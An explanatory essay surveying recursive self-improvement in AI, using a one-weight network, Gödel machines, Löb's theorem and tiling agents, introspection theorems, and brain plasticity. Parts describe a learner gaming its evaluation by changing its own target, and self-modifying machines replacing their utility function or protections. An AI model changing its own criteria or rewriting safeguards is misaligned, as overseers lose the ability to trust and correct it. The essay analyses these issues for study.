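# Can an AI system reason about, improve and control its own learning?

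## What it means for a system to change how it learns

A learning system changes with experience, and a rule governs how it changes. In an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current chatbots and image generators, engineers choose the rule, a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a set of examples. Brains evolved their rule, synaptic plasticity, which is the capacity of connections between neurons to change with activity. Training procedures are software, and AI systems can now write software and run experiments, so it makes sense to ask whether an AI system could understand, improve and direct the procedure that produced it.

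Recursive self-improvement is the usual name today for a process in which an improved system is better at producing the next improvement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits a stricter definition to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term. On his definition, a change counts only if it expands the system's capacity to improve, so a higher score at some task is not enough.

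Informed people disagree about how near this is, and about whether the idea makes sense at all. Leading AI companies say autonomous self-improvement is near, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, called the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves "nonsense". He argued that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models learn essentially nothing once deployed, because developers leave the learning to human experts.

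Some of this disagreement is about evidence, but some is probably about which system is meant. A company that talks about AI improving AI may mean a whole organisation of people, computers and models, while Dupoux and colleagues mean a single network after its release. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and the answer is different in these two cases.

### A network with one weight

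A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Numbers standing for text or pixels go in, the network multiplies and adds them using its weights, and other numbers come out. Training adjusts the weights, which determine what the network computes. Large models have billions of weights, but one is enough to show how training works.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight w, with w = 2. Its training data consist of one example, in which the input is 1 and the right answer is 5. The network outputs 2. Its error is the squared difference between the output and the right answer, (w − 5)², which is 9.

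Gradient descent changes each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The direction comes from the slope of the error curve, which here is 2(w − 5), or −6 at w = 2. A negative slope means that the error falls as w rises. The procedure multiplies the slope by a step size, say 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight:

w → 2 − 0.1 × (−6) = 2.6

The error drops from 9 to 5.76. A second update brings w to 3.08, and every further update removes another fifth of the remaining distance to 5. Somebody chose the step size of 0.1. It is a hyperparameter, a setting of the training procedure that gradient descent uses but does not determine. The update needs only the local slope, not a description of the network, the task or the procedure.

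Developers then freeze the trained model and deploy it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the train-then-infer paradigm. If training stopped at 2.6, the network will go on multiplying by 2.6 however many wrong answers it gives. A large language model can still adapt to examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning, and it can spend more computation on a hard question. The survey separates methods that leave a lasting or semi-lasting change in the model's state from methods that only add computation, whose benefit typically ends with the current answer. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said that Google is exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild", as Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reported.

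### Four ways to intervene

Suppose someone, or some program, wants the network to do better than 2.6 after one update.

They could choose other training data. An example with input 2 and right answer 10 also fits the rule "multiply by 5", but the error is now (2w − 10)² and its slope at w = 2 is −24. The same step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 4.4. Gradient descent itself has not changed. It would also move the weight towards 8 if given a mistaken example, input 1 with answer 8.

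Raising the step size to 0.5 brings w to exactly 5 in one update. This changes how the network learns, and such a change can also go wrong. With a step size of 1, the weight would alternate between 2 and 8 forever.

They could also skip gradient descent and write w = 5 by hand, but only if they already know the answer. This is trivial with one weight and hard with billions. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports, though, that a November 2026 preprint describes a language model that rewrote some of its own weights without training.

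The remaining option is to change the target from 5 to 2. The error is then (2 − 2)² = 0 and the slope is zero, so training no longer changes the network. The network has learned nothing, and its error against the original target is still 9.

This last change and the one that set the step size to 0.5 both bring the error figure to zero, so anyone who watched only that figure could not tell them apart. The evaluation criterion, the measure used to decide whether a change is an improvement, therefore needs as much attention as the change itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, treats every improvement loop as based on a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgment. It ranks those signals from formal verifiers, which check a result by proof, down to a model's assessment of itself, and observes that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where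 the signal ranks higher.

### What changes, and whether a self-description plays a part

The four interventions change different parts of the learning process. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) provides terms for these parts that apply to both people and machines. It distinguishes the rules that constrain what a system does, the mechanisms that can change those rules, and the criteria that select or judge a change. The rules range from low-level rules to control rules, which govern other rules. In the example, the weight is a low-level rule, the update formula with its step size is the mechanism, and the squared distance to the target is the criterion.

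| Intervention | w after one update | Error against the original target | What it alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary update) | 2.6 | 5.76 | Low-level rule |
| Other training example | 4.4 | 0.36 | Low-level rule, with different input from outside |
| Step size 0.5 | 5 | 0 | Mechanism, and through it the low-level rule |
| Writing w = 5 | 5 | 0 | Low-level rule, by another route |
| Target 2 | 2 | 9 | Criterion |

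Data and criterion are hard to tell apart here because both enter the error formula. With the new example, success still means reaching w = 5, whereas the new target changes that value. Choosing a single example does not change how the system learns, but a rule for choosing examples that is kept and reused becomes part of the learning mechanism.

Raising the step size and writing the weight by hand both give w = 5, so the final weight alone does not show which was done. Koch proposes a transfer test, in which a change to the learning mechanism should alter learning across several tasks and a local change should leave the way the system learns unchanged. If both networks get a new target of 9, the one with the hand-written weight moves to 5.8 on its first update because its step size is still 0.1, while the one with the larger step size reaches 9.

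Koch treats the depth of a change and the system's grasp of it as separate axes. A modification is blind if it happens without the system representing what changes or how, as in gradient descent. It is reflexive if a representation of the target or the mechanism helps to cause it. For example, a program changes reflexively if it records "each update removes a fifth of the distance" and raises the step size because of that record. If the program prints the same sentence but a timer raises the step size regardless, the sentence is accurate but has no effect on the change. A fluent self-description from a language model is therefore weak evidence of reflexive change. According to Koch, so are information that researchers can decode from a network's activity and an engineer's ability to read the code.

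Finally, Koch distinguishes between what a system can represent and control from within and what its designers can inspect and change from outside. An engineer can read that w is 2 and overwrite it, while the network cannot access that value. A system may also be able to represent something it cannot control. For example, a person with a complete map of their own neural connections still could not adjust a chosen synapse. Koch conjectures that people describe their goals and strategies fairly well and their neural machinery badly, and that some artificial systems built to represent their own workings could show the reverse. Koch offers a classification and a hypothesis but reports no experiment.

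Changes to the criterion are the hardest case. When designers train a model on human ratings of its answers, they decide what counts as better, so the change comes from outside the model. Koch finds no uncontroversial example of an artificial system that revises its own criterion. The idea also faces a logical difficulty. If the old criterion approves the new one, the old one still governs the change in that sense, and if some other standard approves it, that standard has to be specified. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, makes a related argument about self-modification in general, that the part doing the modifying must stay unmodified while the change lasts. Neither argument rules out a system that changes every part of itself in turn, but both imply that something stays fixed at each moment and that any guarantee about the change is relative to it.

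### Where the system ends

Whether the one-weight network modified itself when w went from 2 to 2.6 depends on what counts as the system, even though the arithmetic is the same in every case. The network alone did not modify itself, because an outside program changed its weight. If the system includes both the weight and the update program, then it did modify itself, in a modest way. If it also includes the person who picked the step size, the system changes its own mechanism too.

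In practice, "the system" could mean the network alone, the network with its scaffold (the code, prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent), or a company's whole training pipeline, including its staff. Koch accepts any of these, provided the choice stays fixed. Moving to a wider boundary changes the object under study and does not show that the smaller system inside has become better able to modify itself. I think this answers many loose claims about self-improvement. A company that trains networks has always changed its own training procedures, so if the system is the whole pipeline, "the system improves how it learns" was true before any AI took part.

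The wide boundary is still useful because AI research does happen within it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a complete research and development system, which may include human researchers, and defines operational closure as the share of AI's potential boost to later AI development that is realized. Closure can be high even with many people involved, if they check and integrate AI contributions efficiently, and low in a highly autonomous workflow whose outputs keep failing evaluation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues that recursive improvement doesn't require a single AI to rewrite itself, and that anyone who claims an autonomous version should specify how much human involvement remains and where.

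In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) examine who makes the decisions that shape learning while it is under way. Their example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and stores new skills as small programs. Voyager tracks its own abilities and picks its next task based on them, but its designers chose the method it uses to acquire skills, and it never revises that method. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that people start every such agent off, but they count a decision as the agent's own if the agent makes it during learning. Voyager's choice of tasks therefore counts as its own, even though humans programmed it to pick tasks.

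### Better answers, a better learner, a better improver

"Improvement" can refer to several things. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. Adding a corrected grasp to its training data is a repair that makes the arm perform better. The rule that selects which failed grasps need correcting is part of the learning procedure. The improver is whatever revises that rule, whether a person, a fixed search program or a component that itself learns. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also calls the learning procedure an "improver", but both papers classify a component by how it is used. For example, a model that predicts the effects of an action helps the robot act when used for planning, and helps it learn when used to generate practice data.

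A system's answers have improved if its error is lower after an update than before, as when it falls from 9 to 5.76. Testing whether it has become a better learner requires two copies with the same starting weight, data and number of updates, which differ only in their learning procedure. From w = 2, one update with step size 0.5 reduces the error more than one with step size 0.1. The starting weights must match because a network that began at 4.9 would look like an excellent learner under almost any procedure.

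It is harder to demonstrate that the improver itself has become better. Suppose a program has found by trial that 0.5 is the best step size for the example with input 1. If it reuses 0.5 on the example with input 2, where the right value is 0.125, the weight jumps from 2 to 14 and the error rises from 36 to 324. A program that keeps both results might infer that the best step size is 0.5 divided by the square of the input, and would then choose the right step size for input 3 on its first attempt. Knowledge from earlier repairs would have improved its next revision of the learning procedure. Luo and colleagues require this kind of improvement as one link of recursion, and they test for it on new failures by comparing the improver with an earlier version that lacks the acquired knowledge.

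Their other, stricter link requires the improved improver to help produce its own next improvement, for example by replacing its table of past results with a better way of finding step sizes. The new version must outperform both the one it replaced and a revision of that same predecessor made without the acquired knowledge. Without the second comparison, the gain might have come only from the opportunity to revise, not from what the system had learned.

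A fixed improver can keep producing better learning procedures without meeting either condition. This is usually the case in meta-learning, where one learning process, the outer loop, improves another, the inner loop. Designers specify the outer loop, and the improvements it produces do not change it. Among the robot studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, some provide evidence of better behaviour, some of a benefit to later learning, and some of a better learning procedure, but none has yet isolated a gain from recursion.

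## What mathematical theory allows and rules out

Experiments on existing systems cannot settle whether a system could in principle rewrite all of itself. One reason to doubt it is that such a system would seem to need a complete description of itself. That description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

### A program that obtains its own source code

Programmers avoid the regress by using one piece of text twice. This line of Python prints itself exactly:

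`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The first half stores a template with a gap in it, marked %r. The second half fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. The doubled percent sign comes out as a single one. The line can rebuild its full text from the template alone, and it can then do other things with that text. For example, replacing `print(…)` with `print(len(…))` in both places gives a line that prints 51, its own length in characters.

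Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, generalises the trick. Let f be any computable procedure that takes a program and always returns a program. Then some program e behaves the same as f(e) on every input. If f turns a program x into "print the text of x", e prints itself. If f turns x into "simulate x for at most T steps", e simulates itself. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) extend this self-simulating program with an evaluator, which scores the simulated run, and a modifier, which returns changed code. They need the step limit because some programs never stop, and the theorem requires a procedure that always returns a result.

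So a program can have complete access to its own code without paradox. But the theorem only guarantees that such programs exist, which is no reason to think a particular neural network is one of them. The network with one weight can only multiply its input by w. A large language model can do far more, but ordinary training has no step that gives it a description of its own weights, whereas the programmer of a self-printing program puts the template there on purpose. An agent's scaffold is ordinary software, so the theorem applies to it directly, though the scaffold doesn't need the trick because it can open its own source file.

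### The Gödel machine

A program with access to its own code still needs a way to decide which changes to make. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The initial program has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver does the machine's ordinary work and can be any existing learning algorithm. A proof searcher looks for useful rewrites. Both are stored in memory that the machine can overwrite.

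The proof searcher starts from a list of axioms. They describe how the hardware changes the memory from one step to the next, what resources each operation uses, which inputs count as reward, and what the designers know about the environment. They also include the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, the initial contents of the memory, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life. The initial memory contains the program itself, so the axioms describe the machine that uses them. As with the self-printing line, this is not circular.

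Next, the searcher runs small programs that write proofs. It works in rounds, doubling the time available each round and giving shorter programs a larger share. The programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so they cannot add an invalid step. They also write candidate rewrites of the present code. The searcher looks for a proof of the target theorem, that running a given rewrite at time t has higher utility than keeping the present code.

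When the proof searcher finds a proof of a target theorem, a checking routine confirms that there is still time to act before t, then hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite can change everything except a few hardware items, such as the clock. It can even replace the solver, the axioms and the proof searcher itself.

For example, suppose a machine's utility is the number of tasks it completes. It completes 1 task an hour and has 100 hours left. Rewriting its code would take 10 hours, after which it would complete 1.2 tasks an hour. The rewrite is worth making, because the machine would complete 90 × 1.2 = 108 tasks instead of 100. With 50 hours left, the same rewrite would reduce the total from 50 tasks to 40 × 1.2 = 48. The two options break even at 60 hours, so whether the rewrite is an improvement depends on how long the machine has to benefit from it.

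The comparison also has to include what the searcher might find later if the machine leaves its code in place. Suppose that one more hour of searching would turn up a different rewrite, which also takes 10 hours but yields 1.5 tasks an hour. Waiting for it gives 1 + 89 × 1.5 = 134.5 tasks, so with 100 hours left the 108-task rewrite is no longer the better choice, and its target theorem is false. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem depends on counting these later rewrites, which ensures that any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for whatever the searcher would have produced later.

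Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal, but the guarantee is relative to the search procedure and the axioms. He assumes that the axioms are consistent, and I would add that they also have to be true. Consistent axioms can still be wrong about the environment, and a machine that starts from such axioms could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

The machine can even replace its utility function, provided it first proves that the replacement is better according to the current one. The machine also does not have to become more capable. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one simple action as fast as possible earns the most reward, the machine may delete its proof searcher.

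### Why nobody has built a complete one

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, although Schmidhuber's group tried. Group member Bas Steunebrink described the work in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk. He considered one technical problem solved. His system, Sleight, lets a program pause and inspect or change itself at any of about 50 million points per second. He was still working on how to describe the system's operation inside a program that the system itself runs.

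Automated theorem provers usually assume that what they reason about does not change during the proof. In a Gödel machine, the prover would have to prove facts about running code that includes the prover itself and has limited time and memory.

The search is also extremely slow. In one version of Schmidhuber's initial searcher, a proof-writing program of length l, built from K possible instructions, gets a share of K^−l of the search time. With 10 possible instructions, a program of 50 instructions gets one part in 10^50. This factor does not grow with the difficulty of the task, so the searcher still counts as optimal in terms of how its running time grows. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after the slow searcher finds a proof that justifies the replacement. Schmidhuber suggests supplying useful theorems as extra axioms from the start, but leaves open which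 ones.

Designers also have to choose axioms about the environment. If the axioms are weak enough to be almost certainly true, little of practical use follows from them, while stronger axioms make proofs easier but are more likely to be wrong. Most later work on agents that rewrite their own code has dropped the proof requirement and relies on testing the changes instead.

### No general test for improvement

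Even an ideal Gödel machine would miss some useful rewrites, because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary rewrite is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues derive a version of this result from Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of the function a program computes, but a more direct argument also covers changes in speed.

No procedure can correctly judge, for every possible modification to a machine with unlimited time, whether it is an improvement. For any program X, the machine could be modified to run X alongside its usual work, without slowing that work, and to switch to a faster method if X ever stops. This modification is an improvement exactly when X stops. A procedure that judged every such modification correctly would therefore also determine, for every program, whether it stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

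The result rules out a single procedure that judges all cases correctly, but particular cases can still be judged correctly. For example, if X counts to ten, it stops, and the modification is an improvement. Proving that a change is an improvement often doesn't require calculating the utilities. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that takes negligible time to make and doubles the speed of a subroutine, which is clearly worthwhile for a machine that will run for a long time.

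A deadline also removes the difficulty in principle. If 100 hours remain, running a modification for 100 hours shows what it does in that time. Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they restrict their evaluator to what happens within T steps. But a complete test on the same machine uses up the hours that the modification was supposed to improve. Schmidhuber wanted proofs partly for this reason, since a short proof can replace a long test. The usual alternative is to try the new code on a sample of held-out problems, which takes less time but can give the wrong answer.

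Instead of proof that a change is an improvement, a system can require proof that it preserves existing behaviour, which is easier to provide. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rules those programs can change. Each proposed change must come with a proof that it preserves existing behaviour, and a small trusted checker verifies the proof. The system accepts a change that makes a number act as multiplication, so that `(2 3 4)` evaluates to 24 while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A language model can propose changes without being trusted, because acceptance depends only on the checker. However, the checker would also reject a change that corrected an error in the old behaviour.

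### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action is safe, and it is considering building a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It seems obvious that the agent should approve the successor, since the successor will also act only on proofs of safety.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, showed that a theorem by the logician Martin Löb is an obstacle to this reasoning. Let S be the proof system that both agents use. To get from "the successor has proved that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", the first agent needs the principle that whatever S proves is true. By Löb's theorem, if S proves the statement "if S proves P, then P", then S already proves P. So the first agent, reasoning in S, can make this step only when S could prove that the action is safe anyway.

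For example, if S proved "if S proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", then by Löb's theorem S would prove that 1 = 2. A consistent S therefore cannot prove this sentence, so it cannot prove the general principle, which implies it. The first agent can still approve the successor's actions one at a time by proving that each is safe, but the reason for building a faster successor was to find proofs that the first agent had not found.

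This difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber answers the worry that later rewrites might be destructive by noting that a proof of the target theorem already accounts for them. That is correct, but it makes such proofs hard to obtain. If a rewrite installs a faster proof searcher, the new searcher may act on proofs that the old one would never have reached, and the old one has to prove in advance that those actions will be good. A rewrite that installs a better solver and ends the search avoids this part of the problem, because the new code's later actions don't depend on proofs.

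One partial solution is to give the successor weaker axioms. If an agent has an extra axiom stating that a weaker proof system is reliable, it can trust a successor that uses that system. But the successor lacks the extra axiom, so each generation can prove less than the one before. If the first agent starts with ten such axioms, each stating that the system with only the earlier ones is reliable, it can have ten generations of trusted successors.

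In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 MIRI report, Fallenstein and Soares studied the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. Another line of work replaces proof with probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch theorems about agents that maximise expected utility, and say that one decision-maker trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it would not prefer to do so.

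Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification if its utility depends only on its behaviour and not on how it reaches its decisions. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything in one calculation does not have to trust any later decision.

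An agent that decides one situation at a time can get trapped in a worse outcome than it could have reached. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. Two green presses pay $10, two red presses pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent expects to press red on the other occasion, pressing red now is its best choice, and it ends up with $5. Demski and colleagues obtain a trust theorem for this kind of agent by assuming that such traps do not occur. They admit that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, and that the field is a long way from offering practical advice.

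So the replies have not produced a general guarantee that would hold under unlimited self-modification. An agent that accepts good evidence in place of proof can still improve itself. It might run the old and new code on the same 1,000 held-out problems, keep the old version as a backup, and switch if the new one does clearly better. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to that decision, because the agent never claims to have proved that every later decision will be correct. People often replace software on this basis, sometimes with bad results. But a small chance of a serious mistake at each step adds up. If each of 100 successive rewrites has an independent 1% chance of doing lasting damage, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. This is one reason researchers concerned with highly capable self-modifying systems wanted proofs.

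### Must some base rule stay fixed?

A rule that changes the learning rule needs something to carry it out, and so does any rule that changes it in turn. It seems to follow that some base rule must always stay fixed, and that a system can never fully control its own learning.

On actual computers, some part of a self-modifying system stays beyond its control. A Gödel machine can overwrite all its software, but a hardwired function still determines how each state of its memory follows from the last. In the MIRI interview, Steunebrink discusses an older idea from programming languages called the reflective tower, in which each interpreter runs inside another and programs can modify the interpreter that runs them. The tower can be infinite in theory, but any practical version has a top interpreter whose internal state no program can reach. Sleight imitates the tower with a single interpreter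 and a stack of saved states. A program running on it can easily break itself, but it can't crash the interpreter.

The second half does not follow. A computer's processor has a fixed set of instructions, but it can run gradient descent today and evolutionary search tomorrow. More generally, a fixed rule that can run arbitrary programs can run any learning rule that can be written as a program, so a system can change how it learns even though the underlying rule stays fixed.

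How much a system can improve itself depends heavily on which part of it is fixed. Leonid Levin's Universal Search tries out all possible programs on a set schedule that it cannot change. Schmidhuber estimates that such methods carry constant slowdowns, typically of far more than 10^1000, which they can never remove. The fixed part of a Gödel machine only executes instructions, so in principle the machine can remove such a slowdown.

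Hosting another learning rule also takes extra computation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fixed rule needs 2,000 examples to learn a new task and a hosted rule needs 50, with one update per example. If each hosted update takes 20 times as much computation as an ordinary one, the hosted rule uses as much computation as 1,000 ordinary updates, half of what the fixed rule needs. If each takes 50 times as much, the hosted rule uses as much as 2,500 ordinary updates, which is more than the fixed rule needs, though it still needs far less data. The system may also have to learn the hosted rule before it can use it. If that takes 100,000 examples, and the hosted rule then needs 1,950 fewer examples per task, the system uses fewer examples in total only from the 52nd task on. All this assumes that the fixed rule can run arbitrary programs and that something finds a good rule for it to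 host. The network with one weight is too small to host another learning rule.

The part of a program that carries out modifications can itself change between modifications, though Perrier argues that it cannot change during one. In a three-step procedure from Zhang and colleagues, the program stores a new modifier's code as inactive data, changes a pointer so that the next run starts from the new code, and then lets the new modifier overwrite the old one. No part of the software has to stay fixed throughout, but the hardware does, and so does any checker that the program cannot modify.

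### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for lasting self-improvement. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines above a critical level of complexity could build machines at least as complex as themselves, while those below it could build only simpler ones. Von Neumann also worked out how a machine could reproduce itself by using a stored blueprint both as building instructions and as something to copy, much as the self-printing line uses its template.

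Zhang and colleagues suggest that the critical ability for AI is introspection, the ability of a system to simulate its own operation closely enough to find and correct its faults. In their informal version of the idea, systems keep improving above a threshold of this ability and stall or get worse below it. Their more careful version is a conjecture that recursive self-modification can last only if the initial system has an introspective architecture. They add that this architecture does not guarantee better performance.

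Their theorems concern formally defined programs. According to the completeness theorem, any introspective program can become any other program through a chain of self-modifications. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that goes through all possible strings in order of length until it reaches one that contains the desired program. Reaching a particular 1,000-bit program this way could take around 2^1000 steps. The theorem covers what a program could in principle become, whether or not any of the changes are improvements.

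The theorem also seems too strong as stated. Under the paper's definitions, a program's stored evaluator and modifier determine its next version. A program whose modifier always returns the code unchanged fits these definitions but never becomes anything else. The proof avoids this case by choosing a convenient modifier, so it supports a weaker claim, that for any target program, some introspective program with a suitable modifier will reach it. This weaker claim still supports Zhang and colleagues' point about safety, that putting a rule inside code a program can rewrite does not by itself protect the rule, so a firm guarantee needs enforcement from outside.

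The converse theorem gives conditions under which introspective structure is necessary. If a finite program can make any prescribed change to any part of itself, computes those changes itself, and gets no copy of its code from outside, it must contain a description of itself and machinery to decode it. This is because such a program must be able to make the empty change, which means producing its whole code. A finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself alongside other material, so the program has to rebuild the code from a description.

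Both conditions limit what the theorem implies about improvement. An agent that opens its own source file gets a copy from outside, so the theorem does not cover it. Zhang and colleagues count such an agent as dependent on external support. That is fair, but the dependence is no reason to expect the agent to stop improving. A system can also improve many times without being able to change every part of itself. For example, a program that keeps refining its method for choosing step sizes may need access only to that method. The paper's conjecture is about lasting self-improvement, but the paper does not prove that this requires the complete self-modification covered by the theorem.

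Zhang and colleagues also prove two theorems connecting these programs to the Gödel machine. If the evaluator accepts only proofs of target theorems and the modifier is a proof searcher, the program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine. The optimality guarantee then applies to it too, but under the same assumptions and with the same impractical search.

The claim about language models is a hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues present it as an assessment of current architectures, which does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They judge that today's models have only fragments of introspection, and offer several possible reasons. Models have no established access to their own weights, which are far too large to fit into their input anyway. A standard model can do only a limited amount of sequential computation in a single pass, although writing out intermediate steps partly overcomes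 this limit. A model's statements about itself may also repeat patterns in its training text. Experiments are needed to determine how much models can detect about their own internal states.

They also argue, less convincingly, that because weights are numerical, a model could represent them only approximately, and the errors would build up over repeated rounds of self-modification. That may be true of a representation inside the network's activity. But a computer stores each weight as a finite string of digits, so an agent with access to the file can copy the weights exactly.

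As evidence for a threshold, Zhang and colleagues point out that current self-improvement methods tend to level off. Self-Refine, for example, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, stops gaining after a few rounds. But a poor judge of answers would produce the same plateau even in a system with complete access to its own code. Zhang and colleagues describe unreliable self-evaluation as the main bottleneck, and treat the damage from training on a model's own output as a separate cause that would affect even a system with a perfect self-model. To isolate the effect of introspection, an experiment would have to keep the evaluator and the data the same and vary only how much of itself the system can read and change. Longer-lasting progress with fuller access would support the hypothesis. A threshold would also require a jump at some level of access, and Zhang and colleagues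 list whether the effect is abrupt or gradual as an open question.

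## What studies of human and animal brains show

People can reason about how they learn. A student who notices that rereading a chapter does little good can try something else. People can therefore consciously control their neural plasticity, if control includes choosing what to practise. Those who say people lack this control usually point out that nobody can decide to strengthen a particular synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another. It is harder to say whether people can control how much they learn from a given experience.

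### How a synapse changes

When a neuron fires, it releases a chemical at its synapses, and receptors on the next neuron respond to it. The more receptors a synapse has, the stronger its effect. *Boosting Psychotherapy With Noninvasive Brain Stimulation* (2024) describes how activity changes the number of receptors. A modest rise in calcium in the receiving neuron favours enzymes that free some receptors from their anchors. The cell then takes these receptors in, which weakens the synapse. A larger rise favours enzymes with the opposite effect, and the synapse gains receptors. Synapses therefore tend to strengthen when the neurons on both sides are strongly active together, which neuroscientists call Hebbian plasticity.

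Researchers can produce a similar effect in people from outside the body. They stimulate a nerve in the arm and, about 25 milliseconds later, apply a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Afterwards, the muscle responds more strongly to this kind of pulse, according to *Reopening Motor Learning Windows* (2026). Reversing the order makes the muscle respond less strongly.

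Joint activity is often not enough for a lasting change. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, acetylcholine and noradrenaline, are chemicals that a few small brain regions release over wide areas. They often act as a gate that permits or blocks synaptic change, although *Meta-SpikePropamine* (2023) notes recent evidence that they do more than that. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (2025) models the role of dopamine in the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, with this rule:

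Δw = f(δ) × y × x

Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, x is the activity of the sending neuron and y is that of the receiving neuron. The factor f(δ) depends on how far dopamine release is above or below its baseline. Suppose, for example, that f(δ) is 0.1 and y is 2. A synapse with x = 3 strengthens by 0.6, while one with x = 0 on the same neuron doesn't change. If f(δ) is 0, neither changes, however active the neurons are. Both synapses get the same dopamine signal, which affects how much they change, but activity determines which of them do.

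This factor resembles the step size in gradient descent, except that the brain sets it from moment to moment. The brain also adjusts its learning rule over longer periods through metaplasticity, in which activity alters how readily synapses change later. Some process like this seems necessary because Hebbian plasticity is unstable by itself. *Metaplasticity framework for cross-modal synaptic plasticity in adults* (2023) explains that a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more active, which strengthens the synapse again, and the cycle continues until the neuron is overexcited.

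The best-known model of metaplasticity, by Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro, adds a moving threshold θ. The receiving neuron's active synapses strengthen if its activity y is above θ and weaken if y is below θ. In a simple formula, the change is proportional to y × (y − θ). With θ = 2, activity of 3 gives 3 × 1 = 3, so the synapse strengthens. A period of heavy firing raises the threshold. If θ rises to 4, the same activity gives 3 × (−1) = −3, and the synapse weakens. The same experience can therefore have opposite effects, depending on the neuron's earlier activity.

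There is still little direct evidence that this threshold matters for learning. *Systemic pharmacological suppression of neural activity reverses learning impairment* (2024) notes that most of the evidence comes from studies of sensory deprivation, such as covering an animal's eye. The paper's own experiments tested learning directly in a mouse model of fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, and found that suppressing neural activity with a drug reversed the mice's learning impairment.

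If the model is right, brains modify their own learning rule all the time. This process is blind in Koch's sense because it does not depend on any representation of the rule. Dopamine and metaplasticity affected learning long before anyone knew about them.

### Rewarding a monkey for the firing of one neuron

An animal can learn to control the activity of a single neuron. Fetz (1969), in *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity*, recorded neurons in the motor cortex of awake monkeys and gave a monkey a food pellet when the chosen neuron fired at a high rate. The monkey usually also received feedback about the firing rate. In one version, a meter arm moved to the right as the rate rose, and the feeder operated when the arm reached a set point. After several training sessions, monkeys could raise the firing rate of newly found neurons by 50 to 500 percent.

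Monkeys learned to raise a neuron's firing rate within a few minutes and could also learn to lower it, according to *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback*. They could also learn to change the firing of two neurons independently, even when the neurons were no more than a few tenths of a millimetre apart.

A monkey might change a neuron's firing simply by moving its arm. In *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity* (1971), researchers addressed this possibility by holding the monkey's arm still in a cast and rewarding bursts of neuron activity, with and without suppression of muscle activity. These rewards could break the usual link between a neuron's activity and that of particular muscles. *Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980) reports 38 experiments in which researchers also monitored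 a neuron on the other side of the brain. As the monkey gained control of the rewarded neuron, the other neuron's firing pattern did not change significantly.

The basic effect has been found in rats as well as monkeys. In *Operant conditioning of motor cortex neurons reveals neuron-subtype-specific responses* (2020), nine rats learned to raise the firing rate of single neurons when the brightness of a light showed them that rate. The 20 trials took about 11 minutes on average.

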